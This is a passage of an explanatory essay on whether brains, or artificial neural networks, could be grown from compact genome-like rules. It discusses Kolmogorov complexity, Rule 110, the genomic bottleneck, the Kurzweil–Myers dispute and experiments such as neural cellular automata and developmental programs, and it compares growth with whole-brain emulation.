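The gap depends on the size of the brain. For the worm *C. elegans*, with 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, the list takes 7 kilobytes, and the worm's genome of 100 million base pairs could hold it more than 3,000 times over. Zador therefore thinks that a worm's genome could work as a lookup table. The list for an adult fly's brain, with 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, would take about 107 megabytes, two or three times the capacity of a fly's genome.

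So a human genome cannot be a wiring list. But such a list is a very wasteful way to describe a brain, so its size doesn't show that an adult brain contains a million times more inherited structure than its genome could describe. The list has enough bits to distinguish every possible network, including those in which neurons connect at random across the whole brain. *Constructive connectomics* puts a naive encoding of a mouse brain's connections at roughly 10 terabytes, but argues that this overestimates the information needed, because growth can produce only a small fraction of the conceivable networks.

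*Constructing graphs from genetic encodings* illustrates how one short rule can specify many connections. Suppose every neuron has a five-bit barcode, which might correspond to five genes that are on or off. One rule connects every neuron whose barcode starts with 101 to every neuron whose barcode starts with 110. Four barcodes match each prefix, so the rule makes 16 connections. With 20-bit barcodes, the same rule would connect 131,072 neurons to 131,072 others, making about 17 billion connections, but would still be only a few dozen bits long.

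The length of the shortest program that produces something, say x, is its Kolmogorov complexity, K(x). For a brain, there is an upper limit:

K(brain) ≤ K(genome) + K(egg) + K(experience) + K(chance) + c

The egg term covers whatever the mother's cell passes on besides DNA. The chance term covers the outcomes of all random events in development, and the constant c covers fixed information such as the laws of physics. Only the genome and the egg carry inherited structure, and the genome's share cannot exceed 0.78 gigabytes, no matter how many synapses form.

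Chance and experience can account for the rest of the petabyte. If inherited rules narrowed the choice for each synapse to 100 nearby neurons and left the final pick to chance, recording those picks would take 6.6 bits per synapse, or about 140 terabytes for the whole brain. That is 180,000 times the size of the genome, but none of it would be inherited.

A 2016 commentary, *Comments and General Discussion on “The Anatomical Problem Posed by Brain Complexity”*, overlooks these terms. It applies the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's theorem that a program cannot produce anything more complex than itself and its data, and infers that full connectomes must be "hugely redundant". The argument is good for the wiring that comes from the genome, but an individual's connectome also contains learned and accidental detail, which may be impossible to compress very far. A copy of that individual would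 need at least the learned part.

### A short rule and a long run

Hiesinger's idea of algorithmic growth concerns both how short the description of the growth is and how long the growth takes to run. TechTalks' *What AI researchers can learn from the self-assembling brain* quotes his account of the feedback between the genome and its products, in which a step that is possible at one moment may never be possible again. In the Brain Inspired interview *BI 124 Peter Robin Hiesinger* (2022), he compared the genome to a book that nobody can open directly at page 255. Reaching a page might take an unlikely combination of 30 proteins that only an earlier stage of growth can bring together.

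He illustrates the idea with Rule 110, a cellular automaton. It consists of a row of cells, each holding a 0 or a 1, which all update at once. Cook (2009), in *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation*, puts the rule in two parts. A 0 becomes a 1 if the cell to its right is a 1, and a 1 becomes a 0 if the cells on both sides are 1s. Everything else stays the same. The full table has one entry for each possible state of a cell and its two neighbours:

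| Left, cell, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New value of the cell | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The bottom row is 110 in binary, and its eight bits are the whole "genome". A single 1 in a row of 0s grows leftwards as follows: 1, 11, 111, 1101, 11111, 110001, 1110011. After several hundred steps, the pattern mixes regular stripes with structures that move and collide. Cook proved that Rule 110, given a suitable starting row, can carry out any computation a Turing machine can.

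As far as anyone knows, there is no general way to jump ahead to a distant row of Rule 110. *The complexity of small universal Turing machines* (Neary and Woods, 2011) reports that predicting Rule 110 is P-complete. Roughly, this means that if a large parallel computer could always find a distant row very quickly, parallel computers could do the same for every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in reasonable time. Most computer scientists believe they can't, though nobody has proved it. The result concerns the hardest starting rows, so others may be easy to predict, and it doesn't rule out modest savings of effort.

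A short description can therefore take a lot of computation to carry out. The rule, the starting row and the number 1,000,000 are enough to describe the millionth row, but producing that row may take a million steps. The computer scientist Charles Bennett used the term logical depth for the work needed to get from a short description to the thing described. Hiesinger told TechTalks that a gigabyte of genome can produce "much much more information" through growth. That is true if information means the length of a list of connections. In Kolmogorov's sense, a deterministic growth process adds almost no information, but it does the work of computing the result.

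But Rule 110 is only a partial model of an embryo. It is exact, so one wrong cell can ruin a computation encoded in the starting row, while embryos develop reliably despite a great deal of noise. Anyone can predict the general form of a kitten before birth, because earlier cats with similar genomes have already developed. Prediction fails for a genome unlike any that has grown before, which is the problem a researcher designing a new growth program would face.

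There may also be shortcuts when the details aren't needed. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld tried to simplify all 256 rules of this type by grouping cells into blocks and tracking only a summary of each block. They succeeded with 240. Rule 146, for example, produces rows that look random, but the much simpler Rule 128 can be used to predict which blocks of three cells are all 1s. Under Rule 128, such blocks shrink and vanish. The only fully predictable summary they found for Rule 110 was trivial. It records that the sequence 01010 can appear in the starting row but never afterwards.

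Whether brain development has useful shortcuts therefore depends on how coarse a description can be and still capture intelligence. This is the question of scale separation again, applied to growth. Rule 110 can't settle it, but it does show that someone can know a growth rule completely and still have no idea what it will produce.

### What gets through the bottleneck

Zador draws a different lesson from the size of the genome. He notes that a colt walks within hours of birth and a spider is ready to hunt as soon as it hatches. Two species of deer mice dig burrows of different shapes, and a mouse raised by foster parents of the other species still digs like its biological parents. Zador concludes that most animal behaviour comes from wiring that evolution has selected rather than from learning.

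Evolution favours such wiring because learning takes time. If one species has 98 per cent of its adult ability at birth and a rival has 50 per cent and needs a month to catch up, more of the first species will survive to breed, other things being equal. Learning is an advantage when the world changes too fast for evolution to keep up, or when it eventually leads to greater ability. A fruit-eating animal may inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local ones are.

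All this innate ability has to pass through the genome, whose limited capacity Zador calls the genomic bottleneck. He thinks this limit may be an advantage. A network with many adjustable numbers can fit its past experience perfectly and still fail on anything new. Evolution can adjust only the rules that produce a mammal's synapses, not the individual synapses, and rules that must serve billions of synapses are more likely to work in new situations. He points to the similar wiring of the visual and auditory cortex as a sign that mammals reuse one general circuit. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues have since explored the idea with artificial networks in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024).

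The argument that a large brain's innate wiring must come from compact rules seems sound, but the evidence that compression is itself an advantage is weaker. Zador notes that one lungfish has a genome more than 40 times the size of ours, so the human genome could have been larger. But very large genomes consist mostly of repetitive DNA. Mutation also limits how much useful sequence natural selection can keep intact, so the genome's limited capacity may just reflect what evolution can maintain.

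Mitchell and Cheney propose that the genome is a generative model, like the one inside a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses training examples, such as pictures of horses, into a narrow middle layer and learns to rebuild them from it. The numbers in that layer, called latent variables, don't list the picture's features, but decoding them with some random variation produces a new horse that resembles the old ones. Mitchell and Cheney reject the common comparison to a blueprint because a blueprint's parts correspond to parts of the building and it doesn't explain how to build it. They consider "program" better, but it suggests explicit instructions carried out in order. "Recipe" is closer still, but too vague to calculate with.

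In this analogy, evolution is the encoder, the DNA sequence holds the latent variables, and the embryo is the decoder. The analogy helps explain how breeders can change one trait without changing the averages of the others, even though most traits depend on thousands of genetic variants and most variants affect several traits. In some image generators, a user can similarly add a beard to a face without changing its age, because combinations of latent variables act independently even when the individual variables do not.

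The autoencoder analogy breaks down in a way that matters for running a genome on a computer. An autoencoder's decoder is ready before it receives the latent variables, whereas an embryo has to build its decoder as it develops, starting from proteins already in the egg. The genome also relies on physics to determine much of the result, including how proteins fold and how tissues stretch and stick. These processes happen on their own in an embryo, but a simulation would have to calculate them or find a substitute that takes less computation. Mitchell and Cheney say their proposal is suited to mathematical treatment, but they still list the genome's "data format" among the open questions, so for now it is a promising comparison rather than a working theory.

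### The Kurzweil–Myers dispute

In August 2010 two bloggers made arguments that depended on what the genome's size implies. The futurist Ray Kurzweil had reasoned that the brain's design is in the genome, which holds about 800 million bytes. He thought compression would reduce this to 50 million bytes, about half of it for the brain, and that 25 million bytes is equivalent to a million lines of code. Myers quotes a press report of this calculation in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*. According to the report, Kurzweil also predicted that scientists would reverse-engineer the brain within a decade.

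P. Z. Myers, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, Morris, called the premise "utterly false". In his view the genome is only data, and the program is development itself, in which cells interact with each other and their surroundings. His example was RHEB, a protein of 184 amino acids. Biologists learned its function through experiments on the other proteins it works with, and nobody could have deduced it from RHEB's short sequence.

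Kurzweil replied that his prediction was for two decades and covered only the brain's basic principles. He said he had never proposed to work out the brain from the genome. His calculation was meant to show that the design is simpler than critics claimed. He added that the brain repeats itself, with one module of the cerebellum occurring about ten billion times. Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) noted that both men therefore agreed that nobody could reverse-engineer a brain by reading its genome. They still disagreed about the brain's complexity. Myers (2010), in *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain*, argued that the information in a seed sets no upper limit on a process that keeps adding information. He wrote that, by Kurzweil's logic, counting the transistors in a processor would show how little information it takes to make an operating system and all its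 games.

Kurzweil has the better argument about the length of the description. Whether the genome is program or data doesn't change the limit, because both are included in the length under Chaitin's theorem. Interactions between cells add nothing to the shortest description if they follow from the genome, the egg and the laws of physics. The processor in Myers's comparison gets its software from outside, so the comparison works for what a person learns but not for the wiring a baby is born with. His claim would hold for development only if the womb supplied a great deal of specific information about circuits, and he offers no evidence that it does.

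Myers is right about the difficulty. A million lines of genome would be code for an embryo's chemistry, and useless without a model of that chemistry to run it on. Even a short program can be extremely hard to understand, such as Rule 110, which takes only eight bits to specify. Kurzweil's figures for how far the genome can be compressed and how much of it is devoted to the brain were also rough guesses. Myers correctly predicted that by 2020 no computer would be able to derive all the functions of an unknown protein from its sequence. Software such as DeepMind's AlphaFold has since become good at predicting the shapes proteins fold into, but a protein's shape is not enough to determine everything it does in a growing brain.

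### Same genome, different brains

Chance plays a part at several stages of growth, and in at least one case it measurably affects behaviour. Some fruit flies walk carefully along a line and others weave. In *A neurodevelopmental origin of behavioral individuality in the Drosophila visual system*, Linneweber and colleagues (2020) found that each fly keeps its own style over time, even among genetically near-identical flies raised alike. Flies do not pass the style on to their offspring.

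The difference comes from a group of visual neurons called the dorsal cluster neurons, whose wiring varies at random between the left and right sides of the brain. Flies with more lopsided wiring kept to the line better. When the researchers silenced these neurons, the link between anatomy and behaviour disappeared, and when they made the wiring more lopsided, the flies oriented better.

Other fly circuits vary too. One set of neurons normally sends axons only to a structure on the right side of the brain, but *Asymmetric activity of NetrinB controls laterality of the Drosophila brain* reports that in about 5 per cent of ordinary flies they connect to both sides. Markovitsch, Mitić and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential formation of Drosophila circuit asymmetry via prolonged structural plasticity*, trace this kind of asymmetry to contacts between the first few axons to arrive, so an early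 accident could plausibly alter everything that follows. Among more than 6,000 fly brains imaged for *Driver lines for studying associative learning in Drosophila*, one had two copies of a neuron that normally occurs once on each side. In another, an axon crossed to the wrong side and still reached the corresponding target there.

These flies had working brains, so the genome specifies a range of acceptable outcomes rather than a single network. Running a faithful growth program twice, with different random events, would produce something like identical twins. The evidence for human twins is indirect. TheScienceBreaker's *What makes us different*, a lay summary of Linneweber's work, calls it plausible that chance in brain development explains some of the differences between identical twins raised together. Linneweber and colleagues traced such a difference to particular neurons in the fly,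 but nobody has yet done so in a person.

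## What has come of growing artificial neural networks?

Since about 1990, computer scientists have tried to produce large neural networks in software from short descriptions, as a genome does in an embryo. The networks they have grown step by step are still small, usually with fewer than a hundred neurons. A related method leaves out the growth and uses a small network to calculate the connections of a much larger one. It has produced networks with millions of connections.

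### A list and a program

The weights of an artificial neural network are the numbers that set how strongly each unit affects the others. A direct encoding lists every weight, while an indirect encoding is a shorter description from which a computer can calculate them. A developmental encoding is an indirect encoding in which the calculation is a growth process, with each step working on the result of the one before.

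A growth rule can be as short as the rule that matches neurons by barcode. Suppose a table of 0s and 1s records which neurons connect, so that a 1 in row 3, column 4 means that neuron 3 sends a connection to neuron 4. Start with a single 1 and, at each step, replace every entry with a block of four:

| Old entry | Top row of the new block | Bottom row of the new block |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 1 | 0 1 |
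| 0 | 0 0 | 0 0 |

After one step there are 2 neurons and 3 connections, counting each neuron's connection to itself. After two steps there are 4 neurons and 9 connections, and the rows of the table are 1111, 0101, 0011 and 0001. After ten steps there are 1,024 neurons and 3¹⁰, or 59,049, connections. The rule takes eight bits, plus the number of steps, while the finished table has 1,048,576 entries.

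An eight-bit encoding can specify only 256 rules, so it can produce at most 256 of the astronomically many networks of a given size. A short encoding is useful only if the few networks it can produce include good ones.

### Grammars, cell programs and HyperNEAT

The table above simplifies the grammar encoding that Hiroaki Kitano introduced in 1990. Kitano evolved the replacement rules with a genetic algorithm, which recombines and mutates the better candidates in a population. In Frédéric Gruau's cellular encoding, from the early 1990s, each cell follows an evolved program whose instructions make it divide or change its connections. In 2003, Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen published a taxonomy of such systems, which ranged from simulations of cell chemistry to grammars that rewrite symbols.

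Stanley then helped develop a popular alternative without growth. HyperNEAT (2009) gives every neuron a position in space, and an evolved function takes the positions of two neurons and returns the weight between them. The function can produce symmetrical or repeating patterns in a single calculation. Hypernetworks (2016) also use one network to generate another's weights, but researchers train them by gradient descent. This method calculates how a small change in each number would affect the error, then adjusts all the numbers slightly to reduce it.

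Najarro and colleagues think few researchers pursued growth because the older methods either could not express enough kinds of network or were too hard to search.

### Neural cellular automata

Interest in growth revived in 2020 with the neural cellular automaton. It replaces the fixed rule table of an automaton such as Rule 110 with a small neural network that researchers can train. Quanta Magazine (2025) traces the idea to an email from Michael Levin, a developmental biologist at Tufts University, to Alexander Mordvintsev, a software engineer at Google.

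In *Differentiable Model of Morphogenesis*, Mordvintsev, Randazzo and colleagues (2020) trained cellular automata to grow small pictures, including one of a lizard, from a single cell. Each cell on the grid holds 16 numbers. Three give its colour and a fourth marks whether it is alive. The other twelve have no assigned meaning, so cells can use them the way cells in an embryo use chemical signals.

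At each step, a cell's network receives the cell's 16 numbers and measurements of how each one changes across the surrounding three-by-three square. From these, it calculates how the cell's state should change. The network has about 8,000 parameters, which are the same in every cell. During training, a random half of the cells skip each update, so growth can't depend on all of them updating at once. The researchers run the automaton for a random number of steps, compare the result with the target picture, and adjust the parameters by gradient descent.

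Nothing in the rule makes growth stop. When the researchers ran their first automata for longer than in training, some pictures died out and others kept spreading. The researchers therefore kept a pool of 1,024 earlier results to use as starting points alongside the single cell. The automaton then learned to maintain a finished picture as well as to grow one.

This training also made the pictures more robust. The lizard could regrow missing parts even though the researchers had not trained it to. Automata that were also damaged during training repaired themselves more reliably, including after kinds of damage that were not part of the training. HyperNCA, a 2022 method, took a step towards growing something that computes, rather than just a picture. It grew a three-dimensional pattern and used it as the weights of a controller, though the conversion ignored the layout of the controller's connections.

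### Neural developmental programs

Najarro and colleagues applied the same idea to the network itself. Their neural developmental program consists of three small networks, with a copy in every neuron. Each neuron has a list of numbers that describes its state, and growth proceeds in cycles:

1. Neurons exchange their states with their neighbours, and one network updates the states.
2. Another network uses each neuron's state to determine whether it should divide. A new neuron connects to its parent and to the parent's neighbours.
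3. The remaining network sets the weight of each connection from the states of the two neurons it joins.

The researchers either evolve the parameters of these networks or train them by gradient descent, using the grown network's score to guide the search. They choose the number of growth cycles themselves. The process is local in that neurons exchange messages only with their neighbours. In the evolved version, however, they exchange enough messages in each cycle for information to cross the whole network, so every neuron's state can reflect all the others.

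Najarro and colleagues tested the programs on simple standard tasks. In XOR, the network has to output whether two inputs differ. In CartPole, it has to balance a pole on a moving cart for up to 500 time steps. In LunarLander, it has to land a simulated spacecraft, and in HalfCheetah, it has to make a simulated robot run.

| Task | Parameters in the program | Grown network | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
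| XOR | 14 | 4 neurons, 7 connections | Solved |
| CartPole | 162 | 10 neurons, 33 connections | 500 out of 500 |
| LunarLander | 868 | 16 neurons, 78 connections | 116 on average, where 200 counts as solved |
| Handwritten digits, 8 × 8 pixels | 13,739 | 98 neurons | 93 per cent correct |
| HalfCheetah | 11,889 | 56 neurons | 29, against 43.1 for an ordinary network trained on the same kind of task |

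In the first three rows, the programs have more parameters than the grown networks have weights: twice as many for XOR and several times as many for the other two. So these experiments show that a local rule can grow a working network, but not that it can compress one. The ratio would improve if the same program grew a larger network, because the program's size stays constant. But larger networks did not always work better. In the gradient-trained version of LunarLander, the score rose to 130 with 48 growth steps and fell to 110 with 128. Najarro and colleagues want future programs to learn when to stop growing the network.

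### Growth that continues into life

The original programs had two weaknesses that later work tried to fix. The neurons' states tended to become identical during growth, so the program could not give them different jobs. *Growing Artificial Neural Networks for Control* (2024) addresses this by giving each neuron an extra state that depends only on its ancestry, so neurons in similar surroundings can remain different. The grown networks also could not change once they were in use.

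In *Evolving Self-Assembling Neural Networks*, Plantec, Pedersen and colleagues (2024) let the network keep changing. Their Lifelong Neural Developmental Program starts with 32 or 64 neurons and either random connections or none. The number of neurons stays fixed, but the program adds, removes and adjusts connections in response to activity and reward. Evolution tunes the 1,854 parameters that control these changes.

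Before the network begins a task, random signals can drive its input neurons for 100 steps, imitating spontaneous activity in the embryo. Evolution also tunes the statistics of these signals. On CartPole, networks that had gone through this phase showed some skill at the first attempt, before receiving any reward. Without this phase, evolution needed 50,000 generations instead of 10,000 to produce networks that could adapt quickly enough to succeed the first time.

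The ability to add and remove connections also helped on some tasks. Programs without it failed completely on CartPole. In a foraging task, where food moved between the two ends of a five-cell corridor, programs with this ability scored higher on average. Programs that could not change the network after the initial phase did not adapt to the moving food at all. But adding and removing connections made no significant difference in most tests on Acrobot, a swinging double pendulum. Only a few runs solved Pendulum, the one task that required continuously varying forces. Plantec and colleagues acknowledge that their networks do not yet match those researchers normally use for such tasks.

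*MorphoNAS* (Glybovets and Medvid, 2025), a more recent system, is closer to embryology. It starts with one cell on a grid whose opposite edges join. Cells release simulated chemicals called morphogens, which spread and suppress one another. If the local concentration of a morphogen passes a threshold, a cell divides or becomes a neuron. Neurons then extend axons towards higher concentrations and connect to other neurons they meet. The genome sets quantities such as the release rates, the thresholds and the number of growth steps.

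Glybovets and Medvid evolved genomes that met targets of 8 to 31 neurons. The targets specified only the numbers of neurons, connections and neurons without inputs, not which neurons connected to each other. The researchers also evolved CartPole controllers with six or seven neurons.

Medvid, Valenia and Glybovets (2026), in *Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks*, grew 50,000 networks from random 54-parameter genomes to measure how common good genomes are. On CartPole, 95.3 per cent of the networks scored below 200 out of 500, while 769, or about 1.5 per cent, scored at least 475. At that rate, a sample of 300 random genomes would have a 99 per cent chance of including at least one that scores 475 or more. CartPole is therefore a weak test of any method for searching growth rules.

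Medvid and colleagues then let the weights change during the task. They tried 75 settings of a simple learning rule on every network and kept the best setting for each. The weakest group gained 2 points on average, but among networks that had scored from 350 to 450, 93 per cent improved, with an average gain of 61 points. Using one setting for all the networks in this group would have lost 86 per cent of the gain. Learning therefore improved networks that were already competent but did little for badly grown ones, and the best learning rule depended on the wiring.

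Other researchers now add neurons during ordinary training. *FlowGenesis* (2026) describes a method that adds or removes neurons according to how their activity changes over time, using hand-written criteria instead of an evolved local rule. This may be a practical way to choose a network's size, but it doesn't test whether a compact genome can produce the design.

### The genomic bottleneck without the embryo

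Shuvaev and colleagues tested Zador's idea that compressing a network into a small genome helps it. In their system, a small g-network (for genome) generates the weights of a large p-network (for phenotype), which performs the task. Each neuron in the p-network has a binary label. The g-network takes the labels of two neurons and returns the weight of the connection between them, so running it once for every pair produces the whole p-network.

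The researchers train the p-network briefly on its task, then train the g-network to reproduce the resulting weights as closely as possible. They replace the p-network's weights with this approximation and repeat the process. The final p-network should then perform well as soon as the g-network has generated it. The researchers treat this initial performance as innate ability.

| Task | Compression | Score before further learning | Score of an ordinary trained network |
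|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 322-fold | 94 per cent | 98 per cent |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1,038-fold | 79 per cent | 98 per cent |
| Small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 92-fold | 76 per cent | 89 per cent |

Guessing would score 10 per cent on either set of images. When the researchers shuffled the generated weights for the digits, the score fell to that level, so the g-network had captured the positions of the weights as well as their overall distribution. In the Atari game BeamRider, a p-network with 3.3 million parameters played almost as well as the fully trained one, even after about 3,500-fold compression.

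These ratios are impressive, but the original networks had many more weights than they needed. The digit network had 636,010 parameters, while a simple linear classifier with 7,850 typically gets about 92 per cent of the same digits right. Shuvaev and colleagues note that ordinary pruning can remove 90 per cent of a network's weights with little loss of accuracy.

The experiments also measured what happened after birth, so to speak. On the photographs, generated networks started with higher scores but then learned no faster than a random network that had reached the same score. For transfer to a new task, the results were mixed:

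- **From photographs to house numbers.** A generated network learned as quickly as one that started with the full set of trained weights, from 92 times fewer parameters. When the researchers generated only the first layer, the network reached 50 per cent accuracy in 3.2 passes through the data, compared with 4.8 when they copied the trained layer directly. Generating only the last two layers slowed learning.
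- **From digits to clothing.** The generated network learned slightly more slowly than a random one.
- **From normal to stronger gravity.** In HalfCheetah, ordinary training often produced robots that slid on their backs or tumbled forwards. Networks generated after 4.9-fold compression ran normally, and when the researchers increased gravity by 50 per cent, they adapted faster than uncompressed ones.

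Compression can remove behaviours that suit only one task, as Zador predicted, but not reliably. Medvid and colleagues also cite an earlier attempt that applied a bottleneck to learning rules instead of weights and performed poorly.

In *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026) used a generator to connect repeated modules of 20 to 80 neurons. The network had to remember a stream of binary digits and report, for example, whether the last several contained an odd number of 1s. Each time it learned one length, the researchers added a copy of the module and a harder version of the task, up to 40 digits. With 80 neurons per module, the links between modules have about 243,000 weights. A generator with the dimensions they describe needs roughly 3,000 parameters, and this number hardly grows as they add modules.

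The generated networks also withstood random changes to their weights better than directly trained ones, but mainly in modules with fewer than 60 neurons, where the saving in parameters was smaller. Part of this robustness might come from the size of the weights. The two kinds of network had weights of different scales, but the researchers made changes of the same absolute size in both, and a given change matters less to a larger weight.

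These generators calculate each weight from the identities of two neurons, without growing the network through intermediate stages in which one connection affects the next. They support Zador's argument that a compact description can encode innate ability, but not Hiesinger's claim that growth is necessary. If anything, they are slight evidence against that claim, because the best compression so far has come from skipping growth.

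Researchers have also tried adding some of biology's randomness. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes a stochastic bottleneck that stores a distribution for each weight and samples from it. *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (2025) cites work in which Stöckl, Lang and Maass evolved only the probabilities of connection between types of neuron. Networks of spiking neurons wired at random with these probabilities could control movement without any learning.

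In an article by Samuel Diamond for Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, Shuvaev suggested that a phone might store a compressed language model and unfold it one layer at a time. The published experiments did not include language models, so it is unclear how much of its knowledge the compressed model would retain.

### Training on activity from before birth

Some researchers keep an ordinary network architecture and imitate only the spontaneous activity that precedes an animal's first experience. The 2019 work on networks grown by noise used waves of activity to wire one layer to the next. *Self-organization of multi-layer spiking neural networks* (2020) extended this by sending waves through several layers, so that all of them could organise themselves at the same time.

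In *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds* (2026), researchers trained transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, on 160,000 simulated images of the waves in a chick's retina. They froze the trained networks and found that their internal organisation resembled that of newborn visual systems. This suggests that a general-purpose network can acquire some of the structure of early vision without seeing any real objects, although the resemblance does not show that the network will perform better.

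The performance gains have been modest. *Unsupervised learning on spontaneous retinal activity leads to efficient neural representation geometry* (2023) reports that networks first trained on recordings from real developing retinas were significantly better at recognising an object after it had moved to another part of the image, but only slightly better at classifying images. That makes sense, because retinal waves show how a pattern moves but contain no information about what a dog looks like. *ReWaRD* (2023) cites earlier work in which training on real and simulated waves improved classification accuracy.

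In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) trained language models on sequences generated by neural cellular automata before giving them any text. Training on 164 million tokens (the small units into which models divide their data) of these sequences improved later language modelling by up to 6 per cent and let the models reach a given level of performance up to 1.6 times as fast. The models had between 400 million and 3 billion parameters, far more than any grown network. The automata supplied only training data, and the models themselves did not grow.

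Given newer evidence, the case for starting a language model on artificial patterns looks weak for now. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) reports that models gradually lose what they learned from synthetic data once they begin training on natural language. Even when natural text was scarce, repeating it was more useful than starting with the synthetic data tested. The paper does not rule out other uses of synthetic data, such as mixing it in later.

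### Why good growth rules are hard to find

The growing table from the start of this section shows why small changes early in growth matter. If an error turns one of the three 1s into a 0 after the first step, the finished network loses 19,683 connections, a third of the total. The same error after the tenth step removes only one connection.

Changes to the rule have even larger effects. The block that replaces each 1 contains a single 0. Changing that 0 to a 1 connects every neuron to every other, giving 1,048,576 connections, while changing one of the block's 1s to a 0 leaves only 1,024. Most search methods make small changes and keep those that help, so they do badly when similar rules produce completely different networks.

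Gradient descent has a related problem. Suppose the growing network has state x(t) at step t and follows a rule f with parameters θ:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), θ)

To find how θ affects the finished network x(T), the computer has to add up the effects of θ at every step and follow each one through all the steps after it:

dx(T)/dθ = Σₜ J(T−1) × … × J(t+1) × ∂f/∂θ

Here J(t) measures how much a small change in x(t) changes x(t+1). If each step multiplied differences by 1.1, a change would be about 14,000 times as large after 100 steps, and the gradient would be unstable. If each step multiplied them by 0.9, the change would shrink to about 0.00003 of its original size, and the gradient would carry almost no information about early growth.

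Training over many steps of growth also uses a lot of memory, because the computer has to keep every intermediate state to calculate the gradient. Mordvintsev and colleagues' pool of earlier results partly avoids this by letting training start from a half-grown or finished picture. Cell division adds another difficulty, because a neuron either divides or doesn't, and gradient descent needs quantities that vary smoothly.

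Evolutionary methods do not need gradients, but they have to test many candidates. In a typical run, Plantec and colleagues tested 1.28 million sets of parameters (128 per generation for 10,000 generations), three times each, to tune fewer than 2,000 parameters. Bad candidates also provide little information. A random CartPole controller drops the pole after about 20 time steps, so a network that learns from experience has almost none to learn from. The best learning rule also depends on the wiring, so evolution has to improve both together.

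These difficulties help explain why, as *Complex computation from developmental priors* notes, evolutionary methods have not yet found powerful architectures systematically. But the experiments have also been small. Najarro and colleagues used one 64-core computer for the evolved programs and a single consumer graphics card for the gradient-trained ones. Medvid and colleagues' whole study took about 7,700 core-hours, or 20 days on a 16-core machine. Nobody has tried growth with nearly as much computing power as companies use for ordinary AI, so it is not known whether it would still fall behind at that scale.

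## What does each route need that the other does not?

Biologists had the fruit fly's genome more than twenty years before anyone had a complete map of its brain, but they still can't calculate the map from the genome. Researchers who want to grow a brain have to solve this problem, while those who copy one can ignore it because they start from the map. The table compares copying with a growth process that follows biology closely.

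| | Copying a brain | Growing one |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements | The wiring, synapse strengths and probably the chemistry of each individual brain | A genome and the contents of an egg, plus many observations of embryos to find the rules |
| Understanding | How neurons and synapses change state | The same, plus how cells divide, migrate, connect and die |
| Computing | Tracing the wiring from images, then running a finished brain | Running development, then running the brain throughout its upbringing |
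| Signs of partial success | A good model of one part, such as a retina, or a brain that acts like its species but has lost its memories | Realistic tissue that does nothing useful, or a small circuit that works |
| Result | An adult with a past | A newborn with abilities but no memories |
| Ways to alter it | Change synapses directly, after finding the right ones | Change the growth rule, then run it again to see the effect |

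Abstract growth programs, such as those that grow small artificial networks, need no data from embryos. Their makers have to search for a good growth rule instead, which takes far more computing.

### Recording the result or rerunning the process

Hiesinger's idea of algorithmic growth implies that nobody can predict what an unfamiliar genome will build without running the growth process. A scan avoids that problem because it records a brain that has already grown, including the effects of chance and experience. The people doing the scanning therefore do not need to know why a particular axon grew where it did.

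Whole-brain emulation needs images of an entire human brain. Even after compression, these would take up 16 to 22 exabytes, at least 20 billion times as much as the genome. Most of the imaging effort would go into recording facts about one individual. A second brain would need its own scan, and neither scan would show which details mattered for intelligence and which were accidental.

A growth model requires less work on the individual and more on the species. Sequencing another individual's genome is easy. Working out what cells do with a genome takes films of growth cones, records of gene expression at many stages, and experiments on mutants, but much of that work would apply to every member of the species. Researchers also have to model the physical and chemical processes that happen on their own in a real embryo.

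They also cannot safely leave out genes that seem unrelated to the brain. In the Brain Inspired interview, Hiesinger gives the hypothetical example of a mutation that makes a common metabolic enzyme 5 per cent more active. The mutation might not affect the heart or kidneys, but if it sped up one neuron just as that neuron was forming its synapses, the brain would end up with different connections. He adds that nearly all human genes play some part in brain development.

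Generating connections from a rule saves storage at first. In 2005, Eugene Izhikevich simulated 100 billion neurons and 10¹⁵ synapses on a cluster of 27 processors. His program regenerated the connections whenever it needed them instead of storing them. One second of activity took 50 days to simulate. Sandberg and Bostrom, who estimate that storing a network of that size would take 8,000 terabytes, consider the method poorly suited to emulation. No short rule would regenerate the connections of a particular person. A grown network would also gradually lose the saving, because the computer would have to store every synapse that learning had changed.

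A newborn network also needs an upbringing. Hiesinger points to critical periods, when a brain must receive a certain kind of input or some abilities never develop. Supplying sights and sounds would be fairly easy. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a convincing simulated environment for all the senses would take several hundred trillion operations per second, a tiny fraction of what a brain emulation needs. Supplying parents and teachers would be harder. A simulated child running at ten times human speed would find the people around it painfully slow, and one running at normal speed would take about twenty years to grow up.

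The makers of a system that develops like a brain would have to bring up only one, because they could copy the educated system like any other file. An emulation can be copied in the same way, so the price of a second scan matters only to someone who wants to emulate a different person.

The two routes also differ in how easily researchers could find the cause of a failure. If an emulated brain falls silent or has something like a seizure, the fault could lie in the scan, the tracing, the neuron model or the simulated body. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore want researchers to test each stage on cases where they already know the right answer. A biological growth model is easier to check, because researchers can compare it with real embryos at every age and see when it starts to go wrong. An abstract growth program has no embryo to be compared with, so its makers may learn only that the network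 scored badly.

Researchers could change any synapse in an emulation directly, or give the emulation a simulated drug, and return to a saved copy if they disliked the result. They would still have to work out which of roughly 10¹⁴ synapses to change. They could edit a grown network in the same way once it was finished. They could also change its growth rule, but that would produce a different individual, which they would have to raise from the start.

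Trying random mutations and keeping the ones that work is probably not the only way to improve such a rule, though Hiesinger thinks it is. Geneticists already know what many mutations do, and researchers have trained neural cellular automata by gradient descent, without random mutation.

### Learning needs some of the same machinery

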